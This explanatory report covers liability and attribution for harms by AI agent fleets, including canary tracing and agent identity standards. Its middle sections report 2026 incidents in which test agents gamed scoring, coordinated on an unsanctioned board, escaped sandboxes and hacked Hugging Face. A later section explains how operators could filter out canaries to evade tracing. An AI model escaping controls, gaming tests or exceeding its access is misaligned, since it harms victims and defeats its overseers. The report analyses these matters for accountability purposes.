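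Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would likely withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October. The withdrawal could matter to fraud victims because national law often covers financial losses that the product rules exclude. But the directive would have been of limited help, since few fraud fleets would have counted as high-risk systems and a presumption about causation is of no use against an operator nobody can find.

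### The break-ins of 2026

In most crimes committed with AI agent fleets, the operator and the developer are different parties, and each can blame the other. But in the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026, the companies were testing their own models, so each was the developer, provider and operator.

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July and spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats.

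About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to a test.

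The figure of 1,200 comes from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. That is a short time to study so many agents. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

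The other companies' incidents were smaller. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

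Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure of the answer. Criminal law is less clear on the question than civil law. Hugging Face, the victim, knows that OpenAI ran the agents, and OpenAI can afford to pay. A fraud claim would not fit, since nobody tricked Hugging Face into parting with money, and a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would require proof that OpenAI knew of or intended the intrusion. Negligence fits better, because OpenAI chose the models, the task and the test environment.

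In a Californian court, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, so the argument would be about whether OpenAI should have foreseen what they did. OpenAI could say that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate like this before. Hugging Face could reply that a company testing models for their ability to hack should expect them to try. The same reply would work against Anthropic, whose configuration error was ordinary carelessness. Hugging Face might still fail to recover some of its costs if a court treated them as purely financial.

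### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it tests experimental models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

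Bonta also alleges that the attack was not isolated, and he lists other targets, including foreign government databases with health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court accepts these figures, the incidents that came before the attack would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk. Some of the incidents came later, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it harmed anybody.

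In OpenAI's public reply, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The incidents at other companies support his point that the problem is common. But even if every laboratory ran unsafe tests, that would not make OpenAI's tests reasonable.

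The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community. Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. The suit doesn't seek damages on behalf of Hugging Face, and restitution wouldn't cover the company's repair costs because it never paid them to OpenAI.

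He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would go to public funds. If the court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson after counting its misleading communications individually.

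### When the operator is unknown, abroad or penniless

Hugging Face's position is unusual, because most victims of a criminal fleet face an operator who is anonymous, lives abroad, or has no money or has hidden it.

Victims can sue before they know the operator's name. American plaintiffs can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over account records. English courts can freeze bank accounts that belong to "persons unknown", as they did for a company that lost money to fraudulent payment instructions in *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2018). These steps are expensive, and victims get compensation only if the money is still there. If the operator lives abroad, the victim may also need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

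Small individual losses also make compensation harder to get. Suppose that a fake dating app takes $40 from each of 25,000 users. The operator gains $1 million, but no user has a reason to hire a lawyer over $40. A group action can combine the claims, but it still needs a defendant who can pay. Users who bought the app's coins through an app store or with a card would do better to ask the store or the card company for a refund.

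Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed how safety suffers when defendants can't pay for all the harm they cause. An operator with $10,000 whose fleet could cause losses of $1 million risks only the $10,000 in a civil suit, and so has too little reason to be careful. Cheap agents make such cases more common, because a person no longer needs the money to employ a large workforce to harm a thousand people.

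The alternatives are to make somebody else pay or to secure the money in advance. The EU Directive allows countries to use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. That provision applies only to the kinds of damage the Directive covers, so a country would need a separate basis to compensate victims of fraud.

### Making the developer pay

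Developers are easier to find than scammers and have far more money. They can also reduce the risk through training and safeguards, which victims cannot do. Victims can sue developers under existing law, but they usually have to show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness legally caused the loss despite the operator's crime.

Some governments are testing stricter theories of liability in court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and strict liability, among other claims. The case concerns ChatGPT's dangers to the public, not agent fleets, but a ruling that strict liability applies to a language model would help other plaintiffs.

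In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. This rule would suit the Hugging Face break-in, where no person wanted the agents to attack. It would probably do little for most fraud victims, because the criminals operating the fleets intend the fraud.

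A broader rule could also make developers pay for intended crimes, but developers often cannot distinguish fraud from lawful use. Making all three developers in the dating-app case pay for the whole loss would punish companies that each saw something fairly ordinary. Making each pay a share would require a court to decide how much a picture, for example, contributed to the fraud. Either way, the developers would pass the cost on to lawful customers.

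Strict liability would also favour open-weight models. A developer who has released a model's files cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and a small developer might have no money to pay claims. If only providers of hosted models paid, criminals would have another reason to run open-weight models themselves. A negligence standard is easier to defend, because a provider would pay only if it ignored warnings or omitted reasonable checks. But victims of a careful provider's customers would still receive nothing.

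### Refunds from banks

Many fraud victims in the United Kingdom can get their money back even if nobody finds the fraudster. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to refund customers tricked into making a bank transfer. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving companies each pay half of the refund. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, and they can deduct up to £100.

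The refund does not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the messages. The victim does not have to prove anything about the operator's state of mind or the model's design, which is a considerable advantage over every claim described above. Charging half of the refund to the receiving company also gives banks a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money.

One objection to the scheme is that banks pay for frauds that they did not start and may have had little chance to detect, while the social networks and AI companies involved pay nothing. Refunds could also make customers less careful, which would raise scammers' success rate. A £100 deduction gives someone about to send £20,000 little extra reason to be careful. But most victims don't expect to be deceived, so the prospect of a refund may have little influence on them.

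A fleet could exploit gaps in the scheme. It does not cover card payments, transfers abroad or cryptocurrency, so it would not refund users for the coins they bought in the dating apps. It also does not cover a bank transfer to the victim's own cryptocurrency account, even if the victim then sends the money to the scammer. In the United States, banks must generally refund transfers that the customer did not authorise, but not those that a scammer persuaded the customer to make.

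### Compulsory insurance and deposits

A government could require operators to insure their fleets, as most countries require of drivers. Insurance would compensate victims when an honest operator could not pay, and insurers might charge less to operators who limit their agents' permissions or keep good records.

Compulsory insurance would cover accidents much better than crime. Criminals would not buy it, or would buy it under a false name. Insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongs, and Californian law forbids them to cover an insured person's wilful acts. Britain has partly solved this problem for motor insurance: the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers from a levy on insurers. An equivalent fund for fleets would make lawful operators pay for fraudsters, and its cost could be much less predictable because one fault in a popular model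 could produce claims against thousands of operators in the same week.

Collateral would provide money for victims even if the operator had disappeared, lived abroad or used a false identity. Before running a fleet, the operator would deposit money with the model provider or another company, which would pay proven victims from the deposit and return the rest later.

The right size for the deposit is hard to set. Suppose operators must deposit $50 per agent. An operator with 1,000 agents would deposit $50,000. If the fleet took $500 from each of 1,000 people, that would cover only a tenth of their losses. A deposit of $500 per agent would cover everything, but a small company with 1,000 agents answering customers' questions would have to set aside $500,000 before it could begin. A large company could easily afford this, and so could a successful criminal gang. An operator who runs an open-weight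 model at home would have no provider to demand the deposit.

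## How can an agent be traced to its operator?

Attribution means linking an observed act to the account behind it, and then to the person behind the account. The evidence is usually split between the victim, who has the messages, the recorded call or the traces of a break-in, and the model provider, which has the account and its log but usually no record of the harm.

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but at first did not know which model had produced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without having a suspect, and that OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

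### What ordinary investigators can follow

Police normally start with whatever the victim has, such as a dating profile, a telephone number or the details of a bank transfer. The dating app can provide the email and network addresses behind the profile, and the bank can provide the name on the account that received the money. These details tend to lead to an intermediary. The network address may belong to a firm that rents out servers, and the bank account may belong to a mule who passed the money on.

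Most companies want a legal order before they hand over records. In the United States, police can usually get a customer's name, payment method and network addresses with a subpoena, but they generally need a search warrant for the content of messages. When the records are in another country, they may have to ask that country's government for help. In 2013 a White House review group found that foreign requests for American records took about ten months on average, and a company may have deleted its logs by then. Police can ask an American company to preserve records while they get an order, but they have to know which company to ask, and a scam message does not show which company provided the model.

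The payment trail is often the most useful lead to an operator because a fraudster has to collect the money somewhere. It helps less with harassment, or with a break-in where nobody pays a ransom.

These methods suit one large theft better than thousands of small ones. If each of the million or so complaints the FBI received in 2025 took an investigator only ten hours (an invented figure), the work would occupy about 5,600 people full-time for a year. A fleet's thefts are even harder to investigate, because its victims may live in a hundred police districts and have lost $40 each, and nobody may realise that their complaints are connected. Investigators could link the complaints through the fleet's accounts at the model provider, since thousands of its sessions may run under only a few accounts.

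### The canary protocol

Developers can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text a model writes. At best, a watermark identifies the model, which many thousands of customers may share. Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator instead place a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent passes the canary to the model with everything else it reads, so the canary appears in the provider's log beside the account the agent uses. Unlike a prompt injection, a canary is not meant to change what the agent does.

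The protocol works as follows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as a police force, that providers have approved in advance. Victims cannot request searches themselves.
2. The authority chooses canaries that suit the case, places them where the agent will read them, and records the time.
3. It sends the canaries and the time to the participating providers, because it does not know whose model the agent uses.
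4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active around that time.
5. If a session matches, the provider either deals with the customer itself or gives the account details to the authority, where the law allows.

A warning may be enough when a company's agent has malfunctioned or an outsider has hijacked it, since the company may not know that anything is wrong. The provider can warn the company without identifying it to the authority.

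If a scam agent answers messages, the authority can pose as a target and write the canaries into the conversation. If an agent doesn't accept contact, the authority has to predict where it will go and place the canaries there. An agent that harasses one person will return to the same inbox, and an agent working through a company's staff list will reach the next name. The authority can leave a file or page containing the canaries that sends an alert when it is opened, which also shows when the visit happened. Prediction is harder when the only clue is a general habit, such as attacking one type of organisation. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test this indirect method. Somebody else's agent might also read a canary on a public page and produce a false match.

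The protocol can sometimes work after the event. A long, distinctive sentence that the victim wrote to the agent can serve as a canary if the victim knows when they sent it and the provider still has the log. Many victims report a fraud weeks later, so tracing the agent this way depends on how long providers keep their logs.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is an exact string of characters, such as a random code, an invented project name or a filename. The provider finds it by searching for that string. A semantic canary is a meaning or style that can survive a change of wording, such as a caller's habit of asking rhetorical questions, a topic they keep returning to, or a web page's use of countdowns and warnings of scarcity. The provider finds it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise such features.

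When the operator is not trying to hide, one random code is enough to trace the agent. An operator who expects canaries might have software rewrite incoming text before the model receives it. Rewriting can easily remove a random code, which the agent does not need. A semantic canary is harder to remove without losing useful information. A romance scammer's agent has to respond to the target's mood and to what the target keeps talking about, and its replies stop making sense if the software removes these. Some lexical canaries, such as filenames, are also hard to remove because an agent exploring a computer needs the real names.

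The authority can make removal even harder by choosing several canaries at random from a long list and accepting a match when enough of them appear. The operator may know the list but not which canaries were chosen. Suppose the list has 50 canaries, the authority uses 25 of them, and a match requires 18. An operator who removes eight of the 50 escapes only if all eight are among the 25 in use. The chance of that is about 0.2% (Chocron and colleagues' approximation gives 0.38%). But an operator who removes 20 escapes about 93% of the time, so the protection depends on how badly such heavy filtering damages the agent.

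### How well the canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. For the conversations, a language model wrote chats and forum threads based on 21 harmful scenarios, such as scams and harassment, and 21 ordinary ones. When the text reached the model unchanged, the search found nearly every lexical canary and produced almost no false matches. When another model paraphrased the text first, the search found only about 20% of the canaries, although the paper's appendix gives a survival rate of around 60%. Either figure is too low for an investigator to rely on a single canary.

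Semantic canaries survived rewriting much better. The table gives the results for one matching rule in each setting.

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Sessions found, text unchanged | Sessions found, text rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | About 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84% | 3.8% |

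The rows are not directly comparable because the rewriting software had the list of possible canaries in the web and hacking tests but not in the chat test. Longer texts also contain more accidental matches. In forum threads, the provider had to require about 13 of 20 canaries to appear to keep false matches near 1%, and at that threshold it found only about 73% of the marked threads.

The web test used 10,000 English pages from a public archive. Many web agents clean up a page before the model reads it, which can delete a canary even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Lexical canaries in the visible text usually survived this cleanup, and each type survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model decided what to keep. Canaries hidden in a page's code often disappeared.

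In the hacking exercises, an agent attacked 15 practice websites and tried to find a secret string on each. Chocron and colleagues measured how evasion affected its success. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 runs (51%) when nothing interfered with the lexical canaries, but in only 4 of 45 (9%) when software tried to remove them. Even then, 77% of the canaries in filenames survived, compared with 50% of those in hidden form fields, which the agent needed less.

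The evidence that removing semantic canaries makes the agent less successful is much weaker. The agent solved 46% of the exercises without any canaries. When there was no attempt to remove them, it solved 50% with three canaries and 21% with five. Given this much random variation, a difference of a few points after rewriting means little. With five canaries, the agent did slightly better when the strongest rewriting software was running (25%) than when none was.

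The tests also used small or older models, such as Qwen 2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model might remove more canaries while keeping more of the useful content. For the hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after comparing results at eight settings, so the results in that row of the table may be somewhat optimistic.

The computation a search needs depends on the traffic in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. Providers already store text as tokens, the numbered fragments that a model reads, and searching these was about twice as fast as searching letters. The speed test covered at most 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a large provider might have to search. Semantic canaries need more computation because a classifier has to examine every session in the window.

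### How many innocent sessions would match

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles 10,000 calls a second, so a one-minute window contains 600,000 calls. The authority uses four semantic canaries and requires all of them for a match. Each is a property that also occurs naturally in 5% of traffic. If the properties are independent, the expected number of calls that have all four by chance is

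600,000 × 0.05⁴ = 3.75

With six properties, it is

600,000 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.01

With four, the provider would expect one genuine match and 3.75 false ones, so any single match would have only about a one-in-five chance of being genuine. With six, a match is almost certainly genuine if the agent uses this provider, but every match is false if it uses another. The window has to be narrow because a longer one takes in more traffic and so produces more chance matches. A window of ten minutes instead of one would raise the 3.75 false matches to 37.5.

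Real properties are not fully independent. Someone who writes anxiously may also repeat questions, so the two canaries will appear together more often than the formula implies. The authority can reduce this problem by choosing properties that are only weakly correlated.

The measured error rates are a more serious concern. The 1% rate for chats would produce 6,000 false matches among 600,000 sessions. The web page test is more encouraging because it found no false matches in 7,000 pages, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.04%, or roughly 260 false matches in 600,000.

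A larger chat experiment tested nine canaries on 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. The classifier wrongly detected each canary in 0.5% of the unmarked ones. Against rewriting software that had the list of canaries, a rule requiring two canaries found 92% of the marked conversations, while a rule requiring four found 47%. If the classifier's errors were independent, the two-canary rule would give about 530 false matches in 600,000 conversations, and the four-canary rule about 0.05. The provider would have to choose between reviewing hundreds of innocent customers' sessions and missing about half of the guilty ones.

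Chocron and colleagues intend the search to produce a shortlist for staff to review, not an automatic ban. The authority could shorten the list further by repeating the test with new canaries, because the operator's account should keep matching and few innocent accounts would match twice.

### Resellers, stolen keys and missing logs

If an operator runs an open-weight model at home, no provider has a log to search. A search of providers' logs will also find nothing if the provider kept no data or the canary never reached the model, so an empty search does not prove that the operator used a local model.

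Anthropic describes a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

If an account belongs to a reseller, the search may find the right session without identifying the customer who ran it. Anthropic investigated one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A match on that account would identify only the reseller. The authority would then need the reseller's records to find the customer, and a reseller that opens accounts with false identities is unlikely to cooperate.

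Customers may not know which model they are using, either. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude over ten days, and showed the users Claude's answers. A canary sent to an agent that supposedly ran on Kimi could therefore have appeared in Anthropic's logs under an account unconnected to the agent's operator. In another case, criminals sold what they called cheap access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model, so records on a customer's computer would lead the police to the wrong provider.

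When someone uses a stolen API key, suspicion falls on its owner, and Anthropic lists this "cover" among the benefits to the thief. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. An owner can help investigators by identifying which requests were not theirs. But many keys leak through public code or apps, where anyone could have copied them, so the owner may not know who the thief was.

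An operator who uses several providers splits the evidence among them. An authority investigating a business like the dating studio might have to ask three providers, and a provider that received only some of the canaries might not have enough for a match. The protocol also identifies only one session at a time. Chocron and colleagues leave open how to combine matches from many sessions and accounts to trace a whole fleet.

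### Privacy and abuse of the search power

To find one operator, a provider has to search the sessions of everyone who was active during the period in question. American police have similarly asked search engines to identify everyone who looked up a particular phrase. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court allowed evidence from such a search because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not rule on whether such searches are proper in general.

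Searching for a random code is less intrusive than searching for a phrase that people might use anyway, because the code should match only the sessions of people whose agents read it. Semantic searches are more intrusive because a classifier has to assess the style or subject of every conversation in the period searched, and the provider's staff may then read some innocent people's sessions.

The search power could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A government could put a canary on a dissident website and find out which accounts had sent an agent to read it. A company could use a document to identify the journalist whose agent summarised it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to registered authorities, record each request, and have the provider review a match before disclosing anyone's identity. However, these authorities can include commercial organisations, and a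 repressive government could force providers to register its police.

Requiring a judge's approval for every search would reduce these risks but bring back some of the delay the protocol is meant to avoid. A compromise would let providers search and warn customers without approval but require a court order before they name anyone.

### From an account to a person

A match shows that a model received the canary in a session under a particular account, but not that this session harmed the victim. If the authority wrote the canary in an email, for example, the recipient's own AI assistant might have read it too. The provider should therefore compare the model's output with what the victim received. If the log contains the same threatening message, written seconds before it arrived, the link is much stronger than with the canary alone.

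Investigators then have to establish who controlled the account. The registered name may be false, and even a completed identity check can mislead. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies also lured people to imitation verification sites, where they completed genuine identity checks for other services. He captured their documents and verified sessions, then used the sessions himself. Network addresses can also mislead. The Chinese dating studio's requests passed through a server in the United States.

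Better evidence might come from login times that match a suspect's movements, payments from the suspect's bank account, or a laptop that holds both the key and the agents' instructions. Operators also reveal information by mistake. The French-speaking seller of stolen card records exposed the address of one of his servers and the access codes for several of his Telegram bots. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Such details can identify a person better than the registration form can, though users can also lie to a model.

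A hundred employees may share a company account, and the provider's log may not show which of them started the session. Investigators would then need the company's internal records, and probably witnesses.

For most crimes, the prosecution also has to prove the mental element. The log preserves the operator's standing instructions as part of each prompt, and these can be strong evidence of it. The log can also clear a suspect by showing that the agent behaved normally until it read a stranger's instructions on a web page.

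The court would also need to know how reliable the match is. American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. The error rates for canaries come from simulated conversations, archived web pages and practice websites. To test the result, the defence would need access to the original log and the classifier's settings, so the provider would have to preserve both.

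Jurors could easily misunderstand the statistics. In the example with four canaries, the chance that a random innocent call has all four properties is about six in a million, but nearly four innocent calls in that one-minute window would still be expected to match. A prosecutor might wrongly present the six-in-a-million figure as the chance that the defendant is innocent. The match would justify further investigation of the account, but a conviction would have to rest mainly on other evidence.

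## Should agents and operators have to identify themselves?

Investigators can sometimes trace an agent whose operator is hiding, but only with a provider's help and usually after the harm has begun. Several researchers and companies propose that agents carry identification from the start. Such a scheme can show which agent is acting, who operates it, or whether the operator authorised a particular act. Identifying the agent and its operator does not by itself show that the operator authorised the act.

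An agent could identify itself in an ordinary web request. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes one line of text for the agent's name and version, another for the user it represents (who may remain anonymous), and a third for a token showing that the user delegated the task.

### Identifying the agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described a possible design in which each ID belongs to one run of an agent, because two runs of the same model can behave differently. The provider that runs the agent issues a code that combines a part shared by all runs of that system with a part unique to this run. The provider also links the ID to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this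 one or were started by it.

The links between agents matter most for fleets. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent starts several others, hosted by different providers, to make scam calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. This works only if every provider in the chain issues IDs. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might also find the user by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

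Anyone can copy a line of text, so the provider has to sign the ID digitally. The provider makes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature also has to cover the message that the agent is sending, so that a criminal can't attach somebody else's genuine ID to a scam.

Some companies already sign their agents' web traffic. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe in a draft standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Major works at Google. The method has four steps:

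1. The company behind the agent publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. With each request, the agent sends that address, an expiry time (preferably no more than 24 hours ahead) and a signature. The signature covers both of these and the name of the website it is visiting.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. The website decides what to do with the request. Akamai, another company that protects websites, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block signed traffic.

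A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major explain that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the key too. If a thief copies the key, the company can delete it from the published list, but websites will accept it until their saved copies of the list expire, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

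Of the 30 agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and connected from home or local network addresses, so their traffic looked human. By May 2026 Google was testing signatures on some of its agents but was not signing every request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026).

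The standard for signing automated traffic is late. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, planned to send finished specifications for approval in April 2026. Its working group adopted the signing draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a record of the draft's history. In November, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) still called verifiable identity the next problem for a web used by agents.

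### Identifying the operator

To connect an agent to a person, somebody has to check the person's identity and link it to the agent or its acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. The person's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only to people entitled to it, as internet companies do in criminal investigations. A website would then learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

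The model provider is an obvious intermediary because it already has the customer's account. Banks must verify customers before opening an account, under "know your customer" rules. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If the provider later finds fraud, it can close the account and reject the same document next time.

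Unlike agent IDs, customer checks cover agents that never identify themselves to websites. But the verified customer may not be the operator, as the resellers and stolen accounts described earlier show. Customer checks also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model. Checks on customers who rent computing power would reach some of those operators, but not those who use their own computers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

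Public registers would let a website find the company behind an agent and complain to it. *The age of agents* (Lee, August 2025) describes one run by Cloudflare. Operators apply through a form, Cloudflare checks their signatures and requires them to follow its policy, and anyone can look up the agents it has accepted. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard entry for such registers. The entry would include the operator's name and contact details, the agent's purpose, and how many requests to expect, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

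The operator supplies most of this information, so a register is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others, perhaps because dishonest sites had the most to gain from certification.

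### Proving that the operator authorised an act

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would extend the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- **A user token.** The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed statement of who the user is.
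- **An agent token.** The user registers the agent with the identity provider. This token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **A delegation token.** The user signs a statement of what the agent may do. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

Before the agent can act, the service checks the signatures, expiry time and permissions. The delegation token can also include an address where the service can check whether the user has withdrawn permission. Withdrawal works only if the service checks that address, and it cannot undo what the agent has already done.

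When an outsider hijacks an agent, permissions matter more than identification, since the agent still has genuine tokens. South and colleagues therefore advise against relying on instructions in ordinary language, which a model can misread or an attacker can override. They suggest having a model translate "do not open the financial folders" into a precise rule for the user to approve. Conventional software then enforces the rule, so even a deceived agent can't open the folders.

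A delegation token could also help a court decide what an operator intended. A signed permission to copy a competitor's customer list would be strong evidence against the operator who told 500 agents to "make me lots of money". But a permission to send email would not show whether the operator expected the agents to lie in those emails.

Official work on delegation is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents, and asked for comments. Guidance from such projects is normally voluntary.

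### How an agent makes a purchase

Payment companies have gone further because they need to know who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how this works when the user is absent at purchase.

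Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for no more than $120 as soon as a shop has them in stock:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which state the shoes, the price limit and the card it may use.
2. A secure screen shows these limits to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The screen's software signs both mandates with the user's key. It also includes the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
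3. The user leaves. When the shoes arrive in stock, the agent fills a cart and the shop returns a signed statement of the goods and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates, open and closed, to the company that holds the card details. That company checks that the purchase is within the limits and issues a payment token for it.
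6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, compares the closed mandate with the cart, and confirms that the purchase meets the user's conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandates and takes the money. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the shoes cost $130, the shop can refuse the sale or ask the user to approve the higher price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires conventional software, not a language model, to make these checks, so a persuasive message from the agent cannot change the result. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. If the user later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what each party approved.

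The shop may also want to know whether the agent is reputable. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can check a signature on each request to recognise agents that Visa has approved. Visa says the agent can also tell the merchant what it is trying to buy and whether the customer already has an account there.

These systems are still developing. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for signing in, announced work on common rules for agents. The rules will draw on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a similar system from Mastercard. Support is also optional in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2. Mandates apply only when both the merchant and the shopping platform support them (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

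### The same purchase with a false identity

Now suppose a fraudster has stolen a card and enrols it under an invented name, Anna Keller. If the company that holds the card details accepts the card and the name, every later step works. The fraudster approves the mandates with their own fingerprint, the agent signs, the shop finds nothing wrong, and the shoes go to an address the fraudster chose. The signatures prove that the holder of Anna Keller's key approved the purchase, but not that she exists or owns the card. AP2's examples assume that enrolment has already happened, so preventing this fraud depends on a check outside the steps they describe.

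Once the real cardholder complains, the card company can block the key and use the mandates to find other purchases made with it. That limits the damage but does not recover the shoes. The records could also mislead an investigator if the fraudster used a real person's name. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves.

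Other frauds would meet different obstacles:

| Fraud | Would the purchase pass the checks? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
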